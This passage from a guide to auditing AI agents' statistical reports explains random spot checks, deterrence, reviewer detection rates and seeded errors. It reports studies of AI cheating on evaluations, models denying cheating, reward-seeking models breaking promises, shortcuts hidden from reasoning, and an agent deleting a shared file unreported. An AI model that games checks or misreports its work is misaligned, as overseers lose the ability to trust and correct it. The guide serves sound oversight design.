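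Zhang and colleagues allow for follow-up questions through what they call an anchored construction. In each round, the reviewer makes a random check with a fixed probability and otherwise asks whatever seems most useful. Only the random part has a known chance of catching a false claim, so every passed round earns credit for that part alone. The agent must not be able to tell from a question whether it is random or chosen by the reviewer. In the schedule example, making a random check in only 20% of rounds raises the number of passes needed from 332 to 1,663.

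For the charging report, the reviewer could use 150 of the 300 checks on figures drawn at random and the other 150 to follow up anything suspicious. If the 150 random figures are all correct, the upper bound on the error rate is about 2%, which is the ministry's limit. The follow-up checks may uncover manipulation, but they do not lower the bound if they find nothing.

Because a single failed check leads to rejection, a reviewer who makes a mistake may reject an honest report. If the reviewer made mistakes in 10% of checks and every mistake made a correct figure look wrong, a perfect report would have practically no chance of passing 332 checks. A second person should therefore repeat any failed check before the reviewer rejects the report.

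Simply questioning a model and judging its answers gives no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend a deliberately wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it. The smaller model accepted 12 of the wrong answers. It accepted 18 when the researchers told the larger model that its questioner was weaker and that it should keep defending its answer convincingly, though the increase could be due to chance.

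Sonnet answered a harder set of 513 questions as well as it could. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 25% of its right ones, so acceptance was no sign that an answer was correct. A newer pair of models did better, accepting 37% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones. Nobody has tested the protocol with human reviewers, and their reliability figures are assumed.

### How large the loss has to be

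A check that usually misses a manipulated figure can still discourage manipulation if the consequences of getting caught are serious enough. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, at first for arms control, as *inspection games*, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

Let p be the chance of getting caught, G the gain from a successful manipulation and L the loss if the reviewer finds it. Manipulation does not pay if

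p × L > (1 − p) × G

The loss therefore has to be more than (1 − p) ÷ p times the gain. At a 3% chance of detection, that is 0.97 ÷ 0.03, or about 32 times.

| What the producer alters | Chance that 300 random checks catch it | How many times the gain the loss must be |
|---|---|---|
| One figure, and the reviewer recognises only half of all wrong figures | 1.5% | 66 |
| One figure | 3% | 32 |
| Four linked figures | 11% | 8 |
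| 50 figures | 78% | 0.3 |

If the reviewer always checks a figure and recognises the change, the producer cannot gain from altering it, so even a small loss from being caught is enough to deter manipulation.

A reviewer who knows roughly what is at stake can rearrange the formula to set selection probabilities. The chance of detection has to exceed G ÷ (G + L). Suppose a consultant would lose a $200,000 contract if the ministry caught a manipulation. If manipulating a figure could earn the consultant a $50,000 bonus, that figure needs a selection probability above 20%. The threshold falls to about 1% if the gain is only $2,000, and the reviewer might set that as the minimum for every figure.

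The ministry's own incentives can undermine the checks. Suppose it orders many reports from consultants who each face the $50,000 gain and the $200,000 loss. A thorough check costs $3,000, always finds a manipulation, and saves $300,000 when it does. Checking is worth the money only if more than 1% of reports are manipulated. If no consultant manipulates a report, the ministry can save money by not checking, but manipulation then becomes profitable again.

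In the standard model, the ministry settles on checking 20% of reports and consultants settle on manipulating 1%, because neither side can then do better by changing its rate. Doubling the penalty to $400,000 reduces the share of reports the ministry has to check to about 11%. Consultants still manipulate 1% of reports, because that rate depends only on what checks cost and save the ministry.

The ministry can do better by announcing that it will check slightly more than 20% of reports and keeping to that rate even after years of finding nothing. Consultants then have no reason to manipulate figures, because they know the checks will continue. If the last 12 reports were clean, the checks may be the reason, so a reviewer who cuts back because of that result may weaken the deterrent.

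### What an AI system has to lose

The consultant in this example can lose a contract, but it is less clear what an AI agent can lose. Rejecting a report costs the company that ran the agent money, but the model doesn't bear that cost and may have no record of the rejection the next time it runs. Withdrawing the model from use hurts its developer, which gives the developer a reason to train a more honest one, even if the model itself has nothing to lose.

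The model's instructions could also mention the penalty. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this on 22 models with 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which the model must break into a system to obtain a secret text. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, for example by looking up a published solution. The strongest warning listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating would mean automatic failure. It lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

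When warned, models also shifted their cheating from web searches towards probing the test system itself. A reviewer who announces particular checks might see a similar shift away from what the checks cover. However, the tasks involved no reports or statistics. The strongest warning also combined a penalty with clearer rules, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

Asking a model whether it cheated cannot replace a check. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models the institute tested would not admit to cheating when asked.

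### Spot checks as a training signal

During training, a penalty can change a model directly, even if the model doesn't understand or fear it. In reinforcement learning, a program called a *grader* scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If altering figures lowers the average score, training should make it rarer, so the deterrence formula also applies here.

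A developer who can verify only a few answers might consider rewarding models for agreeing with each other instead. Economists call such schemes *peer prediction* and designed them for people, such as students who grade each other's essays. Truthful grading can be a stable outcome, but so can grading by length, which lets students agree with each other without reading the essays.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares peer prediction with plain spot checks. In the spot-check scheme, a teaching assistant grades some of the essays that students have graded. The students' reward depends on agreeing with the assistant on those essays and is fixed for all others. The paper proves that this scheme gives stronger incentives for honest work than many schemes that combine the assistant's grades with peer agreement, and that the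 assistant has to grade fewer essays.

The reward needed again depends on how often the assistant checks. Suppose careful grading takes effort that a student values at 1 point, and raises the chance of agreeing with the assistant from 50% to 90%. If the assistant checks one essay in ten, a reward of R points for agreement makes care worthwhile when 0.1 × 0.4 × R > 1, so R must be above 25. Agreement between AI checkers has the same weakness as agreement between students, but comparing a figure with its source does not depend on what another checker did.

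Models also learn slowly from rare checks. Suppose a model gains 1 point when a check misses an altered figure and loses 40 points when a check finds one. At a 3% detection rate, altering a figure loses 0.23 points on average, so training should discourage it. But each attempt yields either +1 or −40, and it would take roughly 3,500 attempts to distinguish the average loss clearly from chance. Developers can avoid this problem by training on tasks with known answers, where a program can check every figure.

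Spot checks may teach a model to report accurate figures, or to report figures that pass the checks. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards accuracy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell them apart.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leaders preferred finishing the task at any cost. In the test, the model had made a promise to its supervisor and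 could finish its task only by breaking it.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. This tendency also grew on average across 14 coding tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared an open OpenAI model with a copy that someone else had trained to cheat on tests. Believing that the grader wanted something changed the original's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the copy's by 86.

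The results suggest a problem for spot checks, although neither experiment involved checking figures and o3 is now an old model. If a developer always checks the headline figures during training, a model that optimizes for the grader's approval may learn to be careful only with those. Random checks of every kind of figure would give it less to exploit. The model might also become less careful in ordinary use if its context suggests that nobody is checking, so the checks should continue after training ends.

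Reading the model's reasoning does not always reveal such behaviour. In tests designed to bring it out, two o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of their attempts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

Penalties can make a model's reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

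The same could happen to an agent's log in the charging report. Suppose the agent writes that it could not open the register for one city and used an estimate. The reviewer should still count the figure as wrong if nobody can verify it. But if the agent is also penalized for the admission, for example because a developer trains the model to avoid such notes, it may leave them out of later logs, and the reviewer will lose the easiest way to find estimates. It is safer to base penalties on what the reviewer finds by comparing figures with their sources, and to treat an undisclosed estimate as more serious than a disclosed one.

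### Differences between models

Some models cheat far more than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing test results for AI agents, including how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating test covers 25 scenarios, and an agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

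Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which each model cheated. Most of the rates below are also in Faisal's article:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
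| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The developer's name is a poor guide to a model's result, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small differences may mean nothing, because there are only 25 scenarios. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though the company says it pays for the public ones itself.

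These percentages are shares of runs on other tasks, so a reviewer can't use them as error rates for figures. They are still a reason to ask which model and version wrote a report, and to plan more checks if that model cheats often. A low rate doesn't justify skipping the random sample, because the person using the model can still change a number afterward.

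## Making sure reviewers notice errors

A random sample protects the ministry only if the reviewer notices the wrong figures in it. The *reviewer detection rate* is the chance that a reviewer who checks a wrong figure recognises it as wrong. Most of the calculations so far assume this rate is 100%.

Suppose 100 of the example report's 10,000 figures are wrong, and the reviewer recognises 60% of the wrong figures in the sample. Each wrong figure has a 3% chance of being among the 300 checked and a 60% chance of being recognised if it is, so its overall chance of being found is 1.8%. The chance that the reviewer misses all 100 is 0.982 to the power of 100, about 16%. The reviewer therefore finds at least one about 84% of the time, compared with 95% for a perfect reviewer.

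| Detection rate | Chance that 300 checks expose at least one of 100 wrong figures | Upper bound after 300 checks with no errors found | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 1.0% | about 294 |
| 80% | 91% | 1.2% | about 370 |
| 60% | 84% | 1.7% | about 490 |
| 40% | 70% | 2.5% | about 740 |

The upper bounds come from multiplying the number of checks by the detection rate, then applying the rule of three. If a reviewer notices 60% of errors, 300 checks are equivalent to 180 perfect ones, and the upper bound is 3 ÷ 180, or 1.7%. When the reviewer does find errors, dividing the number found by the detection rate gives an estimate of how many the sample contained. Finding three errors at a detection rate of 60% suggests that there were about five.

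Checking more figures can make up for a low detection rate when the aim is to judge the whole report, but it doesn't catch errors the reviewer has already missed. If five of the 50 headline figures are wrong, a reviewer with a 60% detection rate who checks all 50 will miss two of the errors on average. Auditors count such misses as part of nonsampling risk.

### How many errors people find

A detection rate of 60% is realistic. In the 1990s Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, had students inspect a spreadsheet containing planted errors. Students working alone found about 63% of them, and groups of three found 83%. If the three members had missed errors independently, the group would have found about 95%, so some of the errors were probably hard for everyone.

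Peer reviewers of medical papers do worse. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes a study in which researchers planted nine significant errors in reports of clinical trials. Reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) used a trial with 607 reviewers at the medical journal BMJ to study which errors reviewers miss and whether training helps. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, later examined ten studies of such training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

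Unlike a peer reviewer, who judges a whole paper, someone doing a spot check judges one number at a time. In the closest test of that task, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers in the US ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A statement above each table gave the company's emissions for a given year and *scope* (a category such as emissions from purchased electricity), "according to the AI". The workers had to decide whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task.

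| Error in the AI's value | Workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Changed digits | 82% |
| Real value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Value that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The definitions were at the bottom of every screen. They required, for example, that a value cover the whole company and be in tonnes. The workers also struggled with a value that was correct because of the difference between two accounting methods, and only 21% accepted it. These rates come from a handful of tables and people without training in emissions accounting, so an expert might do much better. But the rates suggest that a reviewer of the charging report would spot a mistyped number of chargers more easily than one that wrongly included chargers in private car parks.

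### Attention drifts

People who watch for rare events get worse at it over time. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and signalled whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the second.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in such experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A figure in a report also stays in view, so a reviewer whose attention slips for a second can look again. The danger is that a reviewer looks at the figure and its source while thinking about something else.

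Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, measured how much mind wandering contributes to missed targets. Sixty people each did 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of searches for some people and 50% for the others. After one in four searches, they were asked whether they had just been thinking about the task or something else. People missed the T more often when their minds had wandered, especially if it was rare. In most of the statistical comparisons, knowing how common the T was did little to improve predictions of misses based on mind wandering.

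The researchers conclude that mind wandering explains much of the difficulty with rare targets, though probably not all of it. They couldn't assign people to let their minds wander, so tiredness or something else may have caused both the wandering and the misses.

A reviewer who takes a long time is not necessarily paying attention. In the letter searches, people whose minds had wandered were slightly slower to decide correctly that no T was present. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time workers spent on the task and their accuracy.

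Short sessions are a sensible precaution, but none of these experiments shows how short they should be for checking figures. The reviewer of the charging report could split the 50 hours into one-hour sessions and put the 300 checks in random order, so that they aren't always most tired when checking the cities listed last.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew attention to this problem in 2005 with a study in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the effect in many other searches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening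 game whose players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Experts are affected too, as specialists in breast cancer screening missed 30% of a set of cancers mixed into their ordinary workload, but 12% of the same cancers when they were more common.

If the effect carries over to figures, reviewers will become less reliable as AI systems become more accurate. A reviewer who finds an error in every third figure expects to find more, but at an error rate of 1%, they may check 100 correct figures in a row.

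*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in people who label images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. It first reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which students missed an average of 51% of the images of cancerous cells when these made up 10% of all images.

Combining several people's judgments usually reduces errors, but here it made the misses slightly worse. If each person misses a share p of the cancerous cells, and their misses are unrelated, a majority vote of three people misses

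p³ + 3p² × (1 − p)

If p is 40%, a majority vote misses about 35% of errors. If p is 60%, it misses about 65%, because most of the voters are usually wrong.

Reviewers don't need to vote on whether a figure is wrong. One reviewer's suspicion is reason enough to check the figure against its source, which can settle any doubt. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss a given error only 22% of the time.

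Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. One in five of the images that needed labels showed a cancerous cell. Mixed in with these were images with known answers, which the platform used to score people and give them feedback. When cancerous cells were equally rare among the known images, people working alone missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the others. The researchers tried three remedies:

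- Some people got feedback on a balanced set, half of it cancerous. They missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.
- Some gave a probability instead of a yes or no. This hardly changed individual results, but when the researchers combined nine people's answers, the average probability missed fewer cancerous cells than the yes-or-no answers, which missed 28%.
- The researchers used the known images to measure how far people's probabilities were off, and corrected the rest accordingly.

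The correction multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one number, α, and adds another, β, both fitted to the known images. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a probability of 40% becomes 64%, so a cell narrowly judged healthy now counts as cancerous. When the researchers corrected each person's answers and then the average of nine people, the average missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms. When they corrected only the individual answers, individuals' miss rate rose to 58%.

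The same idea could help with figures. Reviewers could estimate how likely each figure is to be wrong, and a colleague could recheck every figure rated above, say, 20%. But blood cells are more ambiguous than most numbers, so the miss rates may be different for figures.

### Trusting the AI's figure

People also miss errors because they trust what an automated system tells them. In a study of several possible influences on this, Beck and colleagues had half of the workers type in the right value whenever they called the AI's value wrong, while the others only had to click. Those who had to type let more of the AI's errors through but also changed fewer correct values, so their accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others).

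Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their views on AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to leave all the checking to the team that chose the AI system.

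Seeing the AI fail did not make people more careful. The AI's first three values were all wrong for half the workers and all right for the rest, but both groups did equally well on the remaining seven. This contrasts with the AI reviewer that stopped looking things up when its instructions stated that errors were rare.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference either, though it was only £0.75. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets more easily when some targets earned larger rewards than others, but that a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

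Every worker saw the AI's values, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made without them. Some of the mistakes, especially those about definitions, may have had little to do with trust.

### Finding the value first

The simplest way to keep reviewers from trusting the AI's figure is to hide it from them. For city 37, the reviewer gets a form with a blank field for the number of electric cars at the end of 2025. The reviewer opens the vehicle register, finds 25,000 and types it in, along with the file, row and column. A program compares this with the report's 20,000 and flags the difference.

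With this method, the program makes the comparison, so the reviewer doesn't have to notice the error. Beck and colleagues asked for extra work only when a value was wrong, which gave people an incentive to accept wrong values. This method removes that incentive because every figure takes the same amount of work. Beck and colleagues suggest removing it by having one group judge the values and a second group correct those the first group rejects.

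The form should name the file where the agent found its number, but not the column. The provenance record for city 37 points to the column for 2024, so a reviewer who went straight there would copy the same wrong value. Naming the file still saves the reviewer some time.

Reviewers should write down their own value before seeing the AI's, and should not be able to change it afterwards. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point with 702 young members of the public in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, they usually received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the right answer, the public switched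 to a wrong answer from the AI in 9% of the trials with AI advice.

The cadets changed their answers less often, whoever the advice came from. They were also more likely to follow an adviser described as thoroughly tested. Their training may explain this, but they also did better in the practice rounds and knew more about AI. Since everyone answered before seeing the advice, the experiment doesn't show how much answering first helps, only that it isn't enough if people can still change their minds. A second person should therefore settle any disagreement between the reviewer and the report.

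Writing down the source location for every figure, right or wrong, also requires reviewers to open the source and lets a colleague repeat the check in a minute or two. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior reviewers using an online tool based on a reporting checklist detected inadequate reporting better than journals' usual review process did.

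Looking up the value works for figures that come from a register or a table. It is less practical for a figure that takes an hour to recompute, and it won't reveal an error if the reviewer and the agent misunderstand the definition in the same way.

### Planting known errors

A *seeded error* is a wrong figure planted to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports in many countries test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software adds a false image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test.

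Seeded errors measure the detection rate and may also raise it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with students who searched for rare letters. In one, 81 students looked for either a T or an O, and each appeared in 10% of the real searches. When the researchers added 50 searches that always contained a target to the 150 real ones, the students found 74.4% of the targets in the real searches, up from 68.7%. False alarms stayed below 2%.

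The improvement depended on which letter the researchers had planted. In another of the experiments, some students again looked for both letters, but all the extra searches contained the same one. They got better at finding only that letter. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at the shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, which may explain this. A reviewer who sees only seeded typing errors may likewise get better at spotting only typing errors.

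Most of the benefit seems to come from making targets more common, because detection also improved when students got no feedback on the extra searches. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, which was associated with higher overall accuracy. Other remedies failed to remove the effect, including forcing people to wait before they answered, filming them, and showing them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also increased false alarms.

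Suppose the reviewer of the charging report checks 300 figures, of which 20 are errors planted by a colleague and 280 are a random sample of real figures. If 1% of the real figures are wrong, the planted errors raise the share of checked figures that are wrong from 1% to nearly 8%. If the reviewer finds 12 of the 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%. With only 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 36% to 81%.

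| Detection rate | Perfect checks that 280 are worth | Upper bound if the reviewer finds no real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 227 | 1.3% |
| 60% | 168 | 1.8% |
| 36% | 101 | 3.0% |

The ministry's limit is 2%, so the report would pass at the measured rate but not at the bottom of the interval. A cautious reviewer would use the 3.0%. (The sample and the seeding test could each mislead, so the confidence in that bound is at least 92.5%, not 95%.)

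More seeded errors would narrow the interval. If the reviewer found 60 out of 100, the interval would run from about 50% to 70%, but checking 100 seeded errors takes 17 hours, a third of the budget. Planting 20 in each monthly report and combining the results would take less time per report. After a year, the reviewer would have checked 240 and would know the detection rate to within about six percentage points, if it stayed constant. Comparing detection rates early and late in each session would also show whether the sessions are too long.

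### Are seeded errors too easy?

Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case this method would make reviewers look better than they are. There is some evidence for this. Reviewers of medical papers found a third of the planted errors in the experiment above, but *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the natural reporting deficiencies. The two studies counted different kinds of problems, so the comparison is rough.

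Beck and colleagues' results show how large the bias could be. If all the seeded errors were changed digits, the workers would appear to catch 82% of errors. But if half of the natural errors were values from the wrong year and half were definition errors, the same workers would catch only about 54% of them.

The best source of realistic seeded errors is the mistakes that AI systems have already made. For the charging report, a program could replace one city's number of cars with last year's number, as happened with city 37, or with a neighbouring city's. It should also change the number everywhere else it appears and recalculate every figure that depends on it. Otherwise the reviewer could spot the error from a contradiction that a real mistake of this kind would not produce. Some seeded errors should leave the number alone and change what the report claims it measures.

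The reviewer can then calculate a detection rate for each kind of error and use the lowest, or weight the rates by how common each kind was in earlier reports. Easy seeded errors are still useful if the reviewer misses many of them. A reviewer who misses 40% of them is unlikely to do better on natural errors that are harder to spot, so the true upper bound is probably higher than the calculated one.

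The seeded errors must not reach the ministry. In the example the reviewer missed eight of the 20, and the check would have added eight wrong figures to the report if these had stayed in. The colleague should plant the errors only in the reviewer's copy and keep a list of them where the reviewer can't see it. The frozen original stays unchanged, which can be confirmed from its hash. After the check, the colleague removes the 12 seeded errors the reviewer caught from the findings, so that they don't count towards the error rate, and applies only the real corrections to a copy of the original. A program should then confirm that none of the 20 seeded errors is in the version that goes to the ministry.

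### Two reviewers

If two reviewers each recognise 60% of wrong figures and miss errors independently, both will miss a given error 16% of the time, so together they find 84%. But checking every figure twice halves the number of figures they can check, so it is better to check more figures once when judging the whole report. If 100 of the 10,000 figures in the charging report are wrong, two reviewers who both check the same 150 figures have about a 72% chance of finding at least one error, while a single reviewer who checks 300 has an 84% chance.

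A second reviewer is more useful for the headline figures, where every remaining error matters. If five of the 50 are wrong, one reviewer misses two on average, and two reviewers together miss about 0.8. Checking all 50 twice uses 100 of the 300 checks, and the other 200 can go to a random sample of the remaining figures.

As with AI checkers, a second reviewer helps less if both miss the same errors. Becker and colleagues describe one study finding that it helps to have two people search for rare targets and another finding that it does not. Whether a second look helps also depends on why people miss things. In *Error-prone states in visual search*, Wolfe and Choi (2025) cite evidence that misses in simple letter searches are largely random, so someone who misses a target once is not much more likely to miss it again. But some targets are consistently hard to find. In *Deterministic miss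 errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. When a display had one easy and one hard target, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with 6.8% expected by chance. In that experiment the same person searched both times, and two people with different knowledge may miss fewer of the same targets.

If two reviewers work separately, their results can be used to estimate how many errors both missed, using the capture-recapture method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose they check the same 300 figures. Reviewer A finds 12 errors, including six of the ten that reviewer B finds, which suggests that A detects 60% of errors. If A's 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 20. Together the reviewers find 16 different errors, so about four remain. The errors B finds can be used to measure A's detection rate just as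 seeded errors would be, with the advantage that they occurred naturally.

The method needs a fair number of errors. A sample with 20 errors in 300 would already be enough to reject the charging report. If only 1% of the figures were wrong, the sample would contain about three errors, and the reviewers might find none in common, so the method would require dividing by zero. They would then have to combine results from many reports.

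It also gives the wrong answer if some errors are harder than others for both reviewers. Suppose a set of figures contains 25 typing errors, of which each reviewer catches 80%, and 25 definition errors, of which each catches 40%:

| | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 20 | 20 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| Definition errors | 10 | 10 | 4 | 25 | 25 |
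| All errors together | 30 | 30 | 20 | 45 | 50 |

The reviewers have found 40 different errors and ten remain, but the combined estimate of the number remaining is five. Estimating the two kinds of error separately gives the right answer, because errors of the same kind are equally hard to find. As with two AI checkers, the estimate still leaves out any errors that neither reviewer can recognise.

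Reviewers who discuss their work will find more of the same errors, which makes the estimate too low. The same happens if both see the AI checker's flags and look harder at those figures. If one reviewer concentrates on tables and the other on text, they will find fewer of the same errors and the estimate will be too high. Reviewers should therefore check the same figures in different random orders, without seeing each other's notes, and compare results only when both have finished.

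## Deciding what to do with the results

Suppose the reviewer draws 300 figures at random from the example report and finds three wrong. Each checked figure stands for about 33 in the report, so three errors in the sample suggest about 100 in the whole, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 290. If the true number is 100, correcting only those three would leave 97 errors in the report sent to the ministry.

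PwC's statement that it was updating a limited number of citations leaves the same doubt, because readers can't tell whether anyone checked the others.

### Projecting the errors

The PCAOB tells auditors to project the errors in a sample to the full set of items it came from. In its example, an auditor checks every 20th item in a list of 1,000 and finds that the 50 checked items are overstated by $3,000 in total. The auditor checked one-twentieth of the list, so the projected overstatement is $3,000 ÷ 0.05, or $60,000. The auditor then adds any errors found in groups of items that were checked in full, and compares the total with the tolerable misstatement.

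The true amount can exceed the limit even when the projection is below it. The PCAOB says that if the limit is $50,000 and the projection is $10,000, the auditor may be reasonably assured that the true amount is within the limit. If the projection is close to the limit, the risk that the true amount exceeds it may be too high.

The charging report has a projected 100 wrong figures, and the limit is 200. But the upper bound after three errors in 300 checks is about 250, so the report may be within the limit, but the sample hasn't ruled out more than 200 wrong figures. The report also fails the rule the reviewer set beforehand, which allowed two errors.

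### From a wrong figure to its cause

Before deciding what to do, the reviewer should confirm each error, classify it, trace it to a script or source, and check every other figure that could have the same fault. A single false alarm can change the outcome. If one of the three flagged figures is actually right, the projection falls from 100 to 67 and the report passes.

Suppose all three errors are real:

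| Wrong figure | Cause | Figures to check | Wrong figures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| City 37: 20 electric cars per 1,000 residents, should be 25 | Misattribution: the script read last year's column | Every figure that uses the vehicle register | 60, from 15 scripts |
| City 81: 310 fast chargers, should be 130 | Honest mistake: the agent copied the number wrongly from a PDF | All 40 figures copied from PDFs | 3 |
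| City 144: average charging price | Fabrication: the number is typed into the code and has no source | Every result typed directly into a script | 9 |

A program can search all 200 scripts for the wrong column in seconds, and checking the 40 copied figures by hand takes less than seven hours. Together, these checks raise the number of known errors from three to 72.

The original number of errors could have been anywhere from 72 to about 290, so subtracting 72 from the projected 100 doesn't establish that 28 remain. The searches also cover only causes that produced an error in the sample. If a report has 100 wrong figures, each with a different cause, a sample containing three of them reveals three causes and leaves 97 unknown.

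The cause of an error can also affect how much to trust other work. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm what they owe and finds many errors. The auditor may then need to reconsider the planned tests of sales and cash receipts. Likewise, if the agent misread the vehicle register because its column names were unclear, the reviewer should check other reports that use the register.

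### Accept, extend, check everything or reject

If the sample had contained only one or two errors, the reviewer could have accepted the report once the agent corrected them and any others with the same causes. Because it contained three, accepting the report would mean changing the rule after seeing the result.

The reviewer can extend the sample if the original plan allowed for it, or if the method permits stopping at any time. For example, a two-stage plan might work like this:

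- After 300 checks, accept the report if at most one figure is wrong and reject it if four or more are.
- With two or three errors, check another 300 figures and accept the report if the total is at most six.

This plan accepts a report with 200 wrong figures about 4% of the time, compared with 6% for the single sample that allows two errors. It accepts a report with 100 wrong figures about 52% of the time instead of 42%. However, about 45% of reports with 100 wrong figures need the second sample, which takes another 50 hours of work.

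Checking every figure by hand would take about 1,600 more hours, so full manual checking makes sense only for a small group, such as the 40 figures copied from PDFs. Complete checking is practical for a much larger group if a program can compare every copied value with the register.

The remaining choice is to reject the report and send it back with a note explaining what caused the errors. For work by an AI agent, this may be the fastest option, since the agent can often regenerate a report in hours. In this example, rejection is the right choice because the faults affect many scripts.

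### Why a corrected report needs a new sample

Once the agent has corrected the report, rechecking the same 300 figures would show only that it had fixed the three known errors, because the other 297 figures were already right. If 97 errors remained elsewhere, the old sample would contain none of them, while a new random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

Corrections can also create errors. If the agent rewrites the function that reads the register, it may fix 15 scripts and break 20 others. The reviewer should therefore freeze the new version and draw a new sample from all 10,000 figures, with a new seed.

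If a report that passed is given a small correction, and a program compares the two versions and confirms that only the intended figures changed, the old sample still supports a conclusion about the unchanged figures. The reviewer needs to check only the changed ones.

Repeated submissions weaken the test. If every version has 200 wrong figures, each version has about a 6% chance of passing, and an agent that submits ten versions without improving them has about a 45% chance that at least one passes. To limit this risk, the reviewer can allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting the first version, 1.25% for the second, and halve the allowance for each later version. The total then stays below 5% however many versions the agent submits. The reviewer should also ask what changed before checking a new version.

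### When an error looks deliberate

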